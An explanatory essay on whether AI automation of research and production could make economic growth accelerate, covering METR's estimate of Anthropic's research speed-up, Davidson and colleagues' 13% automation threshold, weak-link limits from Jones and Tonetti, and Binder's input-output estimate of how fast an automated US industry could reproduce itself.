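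If the index starts rising twice as fast, the pace of algorithmic progress could have more than doubled. Suppose training compute kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, in line with the industry's long-run trend, and algorithms had been improving threefold a year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,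 so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

Capabilities can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks causes other than AI's help probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

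Staff surveys suggest far bigger effects, though METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. Even if that figure is accurate, its effect on overall progress is disputed. Anthropic has claimed that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it observed with Mythos Preview, or about a 40-fold gain. If so, progress would rise with only about the fifth root of research labour, and a 12-fold gain would speed it up by about 1.6 times. Redwood Research disputes the claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and expects a 40-fold speed-up of research labour to much more than double progress.

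In September, two months before METR's report, the writer Ramez Naam argued that no intelligence explosion is imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argued that AI automates only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, that further progress needs exponentially more money and computing power, and that there is no sign of acceleration. METR's findings count against his claim about acceleration, at least for one company, although they depend partly on unreleased models that Naam could not have seen. They support his claim about automation to some extent, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work and isn't confident in this conclusion.

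The pace of progress can double whether or not r is above 1. In the research equation, a sudden rise in R speeds up progress at once whatever the value of β, and only the following doublings show whether progress will accelerate or fade. AI may also help only with the easiest work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such AI to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. If training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency could at most double, even if that step came to need no computing power. Progress would speed up and then slow down until AI learned to improve the other step too.

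## When research and production together make growth accelerate

The research loop in the last section ran on a fixed stock of chips, and the self-copying machines in the section before it used fixed technology. In a whole economy, better software would help engineers design chips, better chips would run more AI researchers, and higher output would pay for more of both. Davidson and colleagues put these links into one model and calculated what share of tasks AI has to do before growth becomes superexponential. On their benchmark figures, 13% of the tasks in every sector is enough.

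### The parts of the model

Final output follows a Cobb-Douglas formula in which equipment has an exponent of 0.4 and labour 0.6, which is labour's share of income:

output = general technology × equipment^0.4 × labour^0.6

Labour is a mix of people and AI. In each sector, AI does a share f of the tasks, and the model combines the two as

labour = people^(1−f) × AI workers^f

The number of AI workers equals software quality times computing power, so doubling either one doubles the number of workers. The economy spends one fixed share of its output on chips and another on ordinary equipment. Each dollar spent on chips buys more computing power when chip quality is higher.

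Three research sectors improve software, chip quality and general technology, which covers know-how in the rest of the economy. Each follows the research equation from the last section, with its own β and its own share of tasks done by AI. If that share is zero everywhere, the model reduces to the standard one, in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows.

### Following the feedback around the loop

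Suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1% and nothing else changes at first. Labour in software research rises by f%, and software eventually ends up f/β% better than it would have been. The same holds for chip quality, with the β for chips. Since AI workers are software times computing power, both gains increase the number of AI workers. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. It runs across sectors as well as within them, because the AI workers added by better software also do research on chips, and those added by better chips also do research on software.

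In the economic loop, f% more labour in production raises output by 0.6f% at once. Part of the extra output becomes equipment, which raises output again, for a total gain of f%. General research also raises general technology by f/β%, and extra equipment multiplies the resulting gain in output by 1/0.6. The economy spends part of the extra output from both sources on chips, so the number of AI workers rises in proportion to output.

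If these gains add up to more than the 1% that started them, each trip around the loop is stronger than the last and growth accelerates. The condition is therefore

f (output) + f/β (software) + f/β (chips) + f/(labour share × β) (general research) > 1

Each f is AI's share of the tasks in that sector, and each β belongs to that sector's technology. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, reached this result more formally by putting the exponents that link the growing quantities in a matrix and checking whether it has an eigenvalue above 1, which means that the links together amplify themselves.

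### Where the threshold lies

With the betas from the last section (1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the general economy) and a labour share of 0.6, the sectors contribute very unequally:

| Sector | Contribution to the sum | If AI does 10% of tasks | If AI does all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | f | 0.10 | 1 |
| Software research | f/1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Chip research | f/0.2 | 0.50 | 5 |
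| General research | f/(0.6 × 3.1) | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Sum | 7.54f | 0.75 | 7.54 |

The sum passes 1 when f is about 13%. If AI works in only some of the sectors, the required share is higher:

| Where AI does tasks | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100%, exactly on the edge |
| Output only | 100%, exactly on the edge |
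| General research only | out of reach |

Chip research dominates both tables because past research on chips was very productive. *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026) reports that keeping up the usual pace of progress in chips took only about 8% more scientists each year. In the formula, a task in chip research counts five times as much as one in production. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) puts this ratio at about ten, which is closer to the formula's ratio between chip research and general research.

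General research is not enough to make growth accelerate, even with every task automated. This fits Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating research might not transform growth by itself. The new model's conclusion is more dramatic mainly because it treats software and chips separately, and research in those two fields has had much higher returns than in the economy as a whole.

Software sits on the edge between fading and accelerating progress because of rounding. The 2025 version of the model used two estimates of β, about 1.2 from the chess program Stockfish and about 0.8 from other software. With the Stockfish estimate, a fully automated software sector contributes 0.83 and its progress fades, while with the lower estimate, AI would need to do only about 77% of software research for progress to accelerate.

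Feedback also raises growth below the threshold. If the sum is 0.5, each round adds half as much as the one before, and the total effect is about twice the initial push. At 0.9 it's about ten times. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI doing 8% of tasks everywhere would already double the economy's long-run growth rate. An economy could therefore grow much faster than today without heading for a singularity, and automating a few more percent of tasks would then make a very large difference.

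The 13% figure depends on AI spreading evenly, which is unlikely. Forethought expects AI companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and they can record their own work as training data. It expects chip research, which has the greatest weight in the formula, to be automated later. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, the tasks are more varied, and the experiments take place in the physical world.

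### How one explosion can set off the other

Fully automated production contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which matches the steady growth of the self-copying machines. Any AI contribution to research then raises the sum above 1. Fully automated software research with a β of 1 also contributes exactly 1, so progress accelerates once AI does even a small share of production or chip research.

Loops that are too weak on their own can reach the threshold together. Take an illustrative economy in which β for software is 2. Fully automated software research contributes 0.5 to the sum, so an intelligence explosion based on software alone would die out. AI also does 40% of production tasks, which adds 0.4 and by itself would only raise the steady rate of growth. If AI then takes over 3% of chip research, the sum rises by 0.15 to 1.05, and growth accelerates. A model of the AI industry alone would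 predict fading progress, and a model of production alone would predict steady growth.

### Six years to a singularity

Davidson and colleagues also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reached a singularity within six years. With the benchmark figures, the sum for this economy is 1 + 0.05 × 6.54, or about 1.33.

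Three-quarters of that sum comes from software, but the other sectors are essential. With β at 1, the growth rate of software is proportional to the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If computing power kept growing exponentially, software would grow superexponentially but would never reach infinity. A singularity requires software to speed up the growth of computing power, which it does through the 5% of tasks in chip research and production.

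The six years start when AI takes over these tasks, so the simulation doesn't predict a calendar date. It also leaves out the bottlenecks that Davidson and colleagues consider important. The 2025 presentation of the model listed other omissions, including construction time, the costs of adjusting to new equipment, and how companies decide what to automate. A new chip plant alone takes years to build, a large part of the six-year period. Such a simulation is therefore a better guide to how strong the feedback is than to how long the process would take.

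The condition itself contains no dates at all. It only separates economies that eventually accelerate without limit from those that don't. How soon this happens depends on how far the sum is above 1 and how fast the technologies are improving at the start. For a single technology with β at 1 and research done entirely by AI, the time is

years to singularity = 1 / (initial growth rate × (sum − 1))

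The table gives illustrative results for a technology that starts out growing at 2% a year, like a modern economy, and one that triples every year, roughly like AI algorithms.

| Sum | Starting at 2% a year | Starting at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 5,000 years | 91 years |
| 1.1 | 500 years | 9 years |
| 1.33 | 150 years | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 50 years | 11 months |

All eight cases meet the condition. The full model has both fast and slow technologies, and the slow ones delay the loops that pass through them. Davidson and colleagues say that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to reach its singularity.

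Ord thinks a minimum time per improvement is a particularly likely obstacle to a singularity. With such a minimum, growth would first run at the steady pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over, and finally settle at a new steady rate set by the speed of machines, until the technology approaches its limits. Superexponential growth would then be a transition between two exponential periods. The length of this transition and the final growth rate would depend on the minimum time per improvement, which the condition leaves out.

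### Forethought's odds for each loop

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how likely the software, chip technology and chip production loops from the first section are to sustain acceleration, each on its own. It assumes that AI and robots do all the work in each loop, and it leaves out human obstacles such as regulation.

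For software, they give about 50%. Studies of how quickly programs become more efficient imply values of r (1/β when λ is 1) of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Better software also gives AI new abilities, which raises r, while the shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. After these adjustments, one estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

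They put chip technology at about 65%. They reduce the historical r of 5 to 3, because thinking accounts for only about 60% of the inputs to chip research and AI would not directly increase the rest. They then double it to 6, since better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. They cut it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and allow for a further reduction because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. The result still seems likely to be well above 1.

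Chip production gets about 80%. Self-copying robots start with an r of 1, and any improvement they make to their own technology raises r. Scarce materials could lower r, although innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

The loop with an r of about 4 gets lower odds than the one with an r only slightly above 1. This makes sense if the odds reflect confidence in each loop rather than its strength. Whether chips will keep improving is a guess about future discoveries, while the effect of robots building robots is easier to calculate. But the production loop's r is so close to 1 that a little scarcity could push it below 1.

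When several loops run at once, their r values add up, which is the condition above with every f set to 100%. Forethought puts the chance that the combined loops are strong enough at about 75% for software and chip technology and about 90% for all three. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would already be 82.5% for the first two and 96.5% for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because several loops would weaken at once if extra intelligence or computing power helped research less than expected.

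These odds don't independently confirm the model. The note draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who co-wrote the paper, and another co-author, Davidson, works at Forethought. The note and the paper also rely on much of the same historical data.

### Will chips keep improving as they have?

Paul Luk of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority discussed the model at a conference. Luk (2025), in *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, pointed out that the low threshold depends mainly on the high returns to chip research, and asked how stable they will be. Changing only the β for chips gives:

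| β for chips | Share needed in all sectors | In software and chip research only | In chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 (Luk's example) | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100%, on the edge |
| No further progress in chips | 39% | 100%, on the edge | out of reach |

β may be higher than in the past. The 0.2 estimate is based on the number of transistors on a chip, while the model uses computing power per dollar. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) says that the cost of a given area of chip now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If so, each transistor is getting more expensive, and shrinking transistors no longer makes computing cheaper. He expects another source of improvement to replace shrinking, as has happened before.

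Forethought estimates that current chip technology could improve about a hundredfold before it reaches its limits, or a millionfold with new technologies that approach the physical limits on energy efficiency. A hundredfold improvement is fewer than seven doublings, so a β of 0.2 might hold for only a short part of the acceleration it is supposed to produce. However, Halperin's 2025 slides report that returns to research on transistor density do not appear to have fallen so far.

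This uncertainty affects the timing of the acceleration more than the condition for it. Even if chips never improved again, AI would need to do about 39% of tasks in the other sectors to meet the condition, which is much more than 13% but still far from full automation. In the six-year simulation's scenario, a β of 1 would lower the sum from 1.33 to 1.13. Growth would still accelerate, but the excess over 1 that drives the acceleration would be less than half as large.

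Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once is a separate limit on all three research sectors. Where the number of researchers reaches that ceiling, a sum above 1 no longer guarantees that growth will accelerate.

### If 13% is enough, why hasn't it happened already?

Davidson and colleagues considered the historical objection that automating agriculture didn't cause a growth explosion, even though tractors produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people invented better tractors.

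One of their answers is that growth perhaps did accelerate in the past. By Forethought's rough figures, world population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Output turned into more people, and more people produced better ideas, in the same kind of loop as in the model. Today's economies don't turn extra output into extra workers in this way, but AI would allow them to do so again. Davidson and colleagues add that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly in software and chips than elsewhere, and that limits outside the model may also have held growth back.

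Luk asked how to reconcile the result with much lower forecasts, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by only 0.7% in total over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of jobs that AI is likely to affect by the fraction of their tasks it could do and the gain per task. Korinek replied in the podcast that this reasonably described the AI of 2024 but left out later improvements and all feedback. Acemoglu in effect estimated the first step of the feedback loop, while Davidson and colleagues modelled what happens if the loop keeps running. Growth may or may not accelerate after a small first step. But Luk also mentioned that new technology spreads slowly, which could keep the first step small for a long time.

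The most important assumption is how the model combines human and AI labour. Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks, and the number of AI workers grows a millionfold while the number of people stays the same. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, effective labour rises sixfold. Each further millionfold increase raises it another sixfold, without limit, even though people still do 87% of the tasks at the same pace. If tasks were harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no number of AI workers could raise effective labour by more than about 15%. The loop would then stop, however fast software and chips improved, unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

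## Tasks that stay with humans

The 15% limit in the last example comes from a general formula. Take the constant-elasticity production function from the first section, but let the two inputs be groups of tasks, X for those that machines do and R for those that remain with people:

Y = [a X^ρ + b R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as X goes to infinity, X^ρ goes to zero and the first term disappears. Only the second term is left, and it is finite. Before automation, the remaining tasks received a share bR^ρ/Y^ρ of all spending. Comparing output before and after gives the largest possible increase:

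ceiling = (remaining share)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table shows how many times output could rise if the output of the tasks left to humans stayed the same and machines became infinitely productive at everything else.

| Elasticity σ | Two thirds of spending remains | 5% remains | 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 160,000 | 100 million |
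| 1 or above | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If humans still do 5% of the economy's tasks and σ is 0.2, infinitely good machines in the other 95% would only double output, as 35 years of ordinary 2% growth would. If σ is 0.8, output still has a ceiling, but it is too high to matter. Jones and Tonetti get roughly the results in the first column for AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by less than 20%. Software makes up 2% of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would add about 2% to GDP even with σ at 0.5.

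How much the remaining human tasks limit output depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which nobody has measured for an economy in which machines do nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a review of studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Newer studies they cite give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. With 5% of tasks left to humans, the ceiling is 3.6 if σ is 0.3 and about 1,100 if σ is 0.7.

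They argue that the true elasticity is at the low end because these studies measure substitution between machines and workers rather than between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them new tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are. They also point to spending on computers. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income going to information technology rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it got cheaper. I think this is good evidence that the elasticity has been below 1, but weak evidence of how far below, because firms also gave computers new tasks during the same period.

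### Cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly grow as a share. This is called the cost disease. When machines make food and goods cheap, people don't buy proportionally more of them, so a larger share of their spending goes to whatever is still expensive. In the ceiling example, the remaining tasks' share of spending rises from 5% to 100%.

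Aghion and colleagues combined the cost disease with automation. In their model, each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, but the falling price of what machines already make lowers it. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the share of tasks done by people approaches zero. Even so, growth and the wage share look quite ordinary. The economy grows at about 2%, and workers earn about two thirds of all income because the economy can't do without the few tasks they have left.

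Some tasks could also hold growth back even after machines take them over, because machines can't get much better at them. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, whose speed has increased by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and faces physical limits. But I expect such tasks to slow growth much less than tasks that only people can do, because an economy can build more power plants, which it can't do with people.

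If people have to do some research tasks and σ is below 1, automating a few of the others just once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth. Continued automation does raise growth, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. In another model, each invention has a first step that machines can do and a second that needs people. When machines make the first step almost instantaneous, every invention soon becomes obsolete, so nobody can earn a return on the second step and innovation tapers off.

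### Evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how weak links have limited US growth since 1950. They used an AI research tool from OpenAI to list the essential tasks in private business and several industries, and to estimate when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

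The March 2026 version of the paper finds that machines in private business got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The gap is at least 3 points in every industry studied, while another version of the paper gives at least 5. The paper also estimates that if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain. The tasks that machines didn't do would have limited the gains from better machines.

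The 87% figure for automation's share of growth depends on the definition used. Firms switch a task to machines when the machines cost the same as workers, so the switch adds nothing at first, and a definition that counts only the switch puts automation's contribution at zero. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives automation's share as around half.

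The weakest part is the AI tool's judgement of which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti call this a heroic measurement. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, the minimum gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that machines improve much faster than people.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future with a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. In their first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

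In three versions of this scenario, all tasks are eventually automated, 3% are never automated, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so someone observing the economy in 2060 couldn't tell which one it was on. After those 75 years, growth explodes in the first version and eventually falls to 0.5% a year in the second, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks.

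In the third case, the long-run growth rate is

growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth (1% a year) and Φ is the strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and output. Their estimate of Φ for private business is 0.95, which gives 19% a year. At 0.97 it would be 32%, and at 1 growth would never settle at a steady rate. So even the cautious scenario comes close to explosive growth in the long run, but it takes so long to get there that this hardly affects the present century.

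The second scenario assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they took over about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth starts at 4.2%, twice the actual rate, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but that large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert matrices quickly, for example, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Weak links could also make AI dangerous sooner, since a system that depends on every link can fail when one breaks. An AI that is superhuman only at software could already help someone attack the financial system. Conversable Economist's *Growth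 effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes the essay as a reason to expect AI to add only modestly to medium-term growth.

Critics have mostly objected that automation proceeds too slowly in these scenarios. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The post puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% in 2040, compared with nearly 10% in the March version.

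### Can automation outrun the weak links?

The ceiling formula holds the set of remaining tasks fixed. If machines keep taking over tasks, the ceiling rises, because each step removes a weak link and lets workers concentrate on what is left. When people are equally productive at all tasks, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that the ceiling rises at a rate of

x / (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3 and the historical x of 1.7%, this gives 2.4% a year, close to the actual growth of labour productivity in their data. For the ceiling to rise by 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, roughly ten times as many as in the past. For growth to keep accelerating, that fraction would have to keep rising.

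Automation can also be so fast that people are no longer the main constraint. Aghion and colleagues note that if machines take over tasks quickly enough relative to investment, capital's share of income approaches 100%, even though tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Growth then depends on how fast machines can build more machines, which is the rate s/v − δ from the second section. If there is no other technical progress, long-run growth in their model is therefore the lower of x/(1 − σ) and s/v − δ.

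Davidson and colleagues, whose 13% threshold relies on an elasticity of 1, also found that sufficiently fast automation can overcome bottlenecks when the elasticity is lower. This answers the objection that an elasticity below 1 alone rules out accelerating growth. But the result depends on AI continuing to automate new tasks fast enough. If automation stalls with 5% of tasks left, the ceiling on output stops rising.

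*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason why automation might keep going. In its model, performing a task generates data that make machines better at it, so human workers in effect train the machines that will take over their jobs. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the economy has to keep performing the ones that machines do badly, and this generates the data needed to automate them.

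In this model, machines eventually do almost everything whenever σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If tasks are easy to substitute and extra data keep bringing large enough gains, automation may instead concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data, and it can stop partway. Wages then grow without limit, whereas they stagnate under full automation. Easy substitution therefore helps workers in the long run, because the economy has less need to automate the tasks they still do.

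However, eventual automation can be very slow. With a fixed capital stock, the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. For example, if the share fell in proportion to 1/time and was 10% after 10 years, it would still be 1% after 100. Data from one task can also help automate others, so a cluster of closely related industries may automate quickly while the rest of the economy automates later, once useful data reaches it.

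If the economy can also accumulate capital, output reaches infinity in finite time, even when tasks are strong complements and data have steeply diminishing returns. This result assumes that data never lose their value and that machines, once they have learned enough, can completely replace people at any task. Tasks that leave no useful record, or that people insist on having a person do, don't fit the model.

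### Where the freed workers go

The ceilings in the table also apply only if the output of the remaining tasks stays the same, but automation frees most of the workforce to do them. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

The 20-fold figure is exact if production needs all tasks in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero). At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from moving workers multiplies the 3.6 in the table, so output could rise about 72-fold. But this assumes that workers start evenly spread over all tasks. If machines already do 81% of tasks, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, and 5% of all tasks stay human, the number of workers per human task can rise only about fourfold, and output could reach at most about 8.5 times today's level. If Binder's one in 20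 refers only to the tasks people do now, the full 20-fold rise in workers per task is possible.

His argument also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. This is plausible if the last tasks are fetching parts or handling awkward objects, for example, but much less so if they require a rare talent or ten years of training. If output doubled every year, as in Binder's industry model, a 20-fold expansion would take little more than four years, though he expects the first doubling to take several years. To avoid a slowdown, AI would have to learn the last tasks before the expansion ends.

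### Services that people want from people

Some work may remain human even if machines can do it perfectly well. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value comes partly from having a person involved. Patel's examples are a ballerina and a barista. Automation can't make more people, so these goods and services would stay scarce while almost everything else became abundant.

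Patel doubts that these tasks would make up a large part of the economy, because people would spend part of their wealth on automated goods, and machines would not buy coffee from a human barista. Imas warns against confident forecasts in either direction. In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo correctly saw that machines would take over many existing jobs, but he missed that people would spend the money they saved on services, which created new jobs. Imas says economists still have no data on how consumer demand would respond to such large price changes.

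A human service limits the industrial explosion only if it is an input to making machines. A robot factory needs steel, electricity and machining, but it doesn't need ballet dancers. Binder accepts that human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods, and that people may always want human babysitters and singers. He argues that physical production can still grow, because the machines don't depend on these services. The ceiling then applies to the value people get from consuming goods and human services together, while the number of factories can keep rising.

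The same preference would matter much more inside the production loop. If the law required a human inspector to approve every new factory, or if investors insisted on human managers, growth in the number of factories would depend on how many each person could handle. The workforce could move into these jobs, as in Binder's argument, but automation could not remove the limit unless people changed the rule.

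## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

If machines can do every job involved in making more machines, production can grow as fast as the whole set of machines can copy itself. In the one-good economy, the fastest possible growth was 1/v − δ a year, where v is capital per unit of annual output. For a real country, though, v combines very different kinds of capital, and Binder complains that standard models add bulldozers to bridges. Much of a country's capital is houses, shops and offices, which don't make machines, so its average v is a poor guide to how fast its industry could expand.

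Input-output tables replace the single number with a separate list of inputs for each industry. The entry for aluminium smelting might record how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That economy still ran on human labour and grew at an ordinary pace, so his accuracy is only modest evidence that the method would work for an economy that doubles every year.

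### The balance equation

Everything an industry makes in a year goes to one of five uses:

output = use in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment + consumption + exports

To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate g. An industry growing at 50% a year then needs new equipment worth 50% of its existing stock each year. With x as the list of industry outputs, the balance becomes

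x = Ax + Dx + gBx

A holds the inputs that each dollar of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out, and B the stock of equipment in use. At a low growth rate g, industries make more than they need. This surplus shrinks as g rises and reaches zero at the maximum growth rate. The solution also determines how large each industry has to be relative to the others.

The mathematician John von Neumann posed the problem more generally. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes an economy in which the intensity of each production process is a choice, and the good with the lowest ratio of output to input limits how fast the whole economy can grow. For example, extra steel does not speed up growth if the economy is short of machine tools.

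An illustrative economy with two industries shows how the calculation works:

| | Machines | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used per dollar of output | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Machine stock per dollar of yearly output | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Machines wearing out each year | 10% | 10% |

To make 100 of machines a year, this economy needs 50 of materials, since 40 go to the machine makers and 10 go back into producing materials. The two industries need machines worth 80 and 75, or 155 in total. Of the 100 new machines, 15.5 replace worn-out ones, and the other 84.5 enlarge the stock of 155 by 54.5%. As a formula:

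maximum growth rate = 1/1.55 − 0.10 ≈ 0.55 a year

At this rate the economy doubles in 1.3 years. The figure of 1.55 covers the machines that make machines and the machines that make materials for them. Without the machines that make materials, the formula would give 1/0.8 − 0.1 = 1.15 a year, more than twice as fast. With hundreds of industries, the counterpart of 1.55 is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of direct and indirect capital requirements. *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (2017) calls the inverse of that eigenvalue the technological growth rate.

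Suppose the same economy also has houses worth 500 that yield 50 a year in rent. Total capital is then 655 and net output 150, so v is about 4.4, and the one-good formula gives a maximum growth rate of only 13% a year. But making machines doesn't require houses, so industry could still grow at 55%.

The result doesn't depend on prices either. If materials cost twice as much, a dollar of machines would need 0.8 of materials, but a dollar of materials would need only 0.75 of machines, and the total would still be 1.55. This independence is useful because full automation would change prices enormously. But it applies only to relative prices between industries, because each row of a real table averages many products, and their relative prices affect the average.

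### Binder's estimate for the United States

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (revised May 2026), Binder solves this equation for the US economy. He starts from the 2017 tables for 398 industries and adds one industry that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He breaks down each industry's capital using about 60 types of asset, each with its own rate of wear. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%. He also adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, since private firms depend on them, bringing the total capital stock to about $34 trillion.

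Most plants stand idle for much of the week, so the answer depends on how hard machines work. Binder uses a Census Bureau survey of plant capacity to define four levels. The table gives the maximum growth rate per year at each level:

| Use of existing plants | Free labour | Priced labour | Robots and computing at 10× the cost | Doubling time, priced labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
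| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of every week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

The rates in the table are continuous. The lowest, 0.33, is equivalent to 39% annual growth, so every entry is above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows, because robots can do maintenance faster than people but machines still have to cool down. In his later calculations, construction delays, costlier minerals and energy, and consumption all lower the rates.

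Longer hours help because the same equipment produces more output. In the two-industry example, running the machines twice as long would halve 1.55 to 0.775 and raise the growth rate to 1.19 a year. This assumes machines wear out with age, not use. If wear rose in proportion to output, Binder's rates would be about 2.5 percentage points lower in the third row and 9 points lower in the fourth.

To grow at these rates, the US economy would have to shift towards heavy industry. Construction, machinery, metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics would rise from about a tenth of output today to more than three fifths, with machinery alone rising from 1.1% to 17%. This shift takes time, so the economy could not grow at the maximum rate immediately.

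### Robots and computing

The free-labour column leaves out the capital needed to replace workers. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Working around the clock, one robot replaces about four full-time workers who each earn $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about 10 cents' worth of robots.

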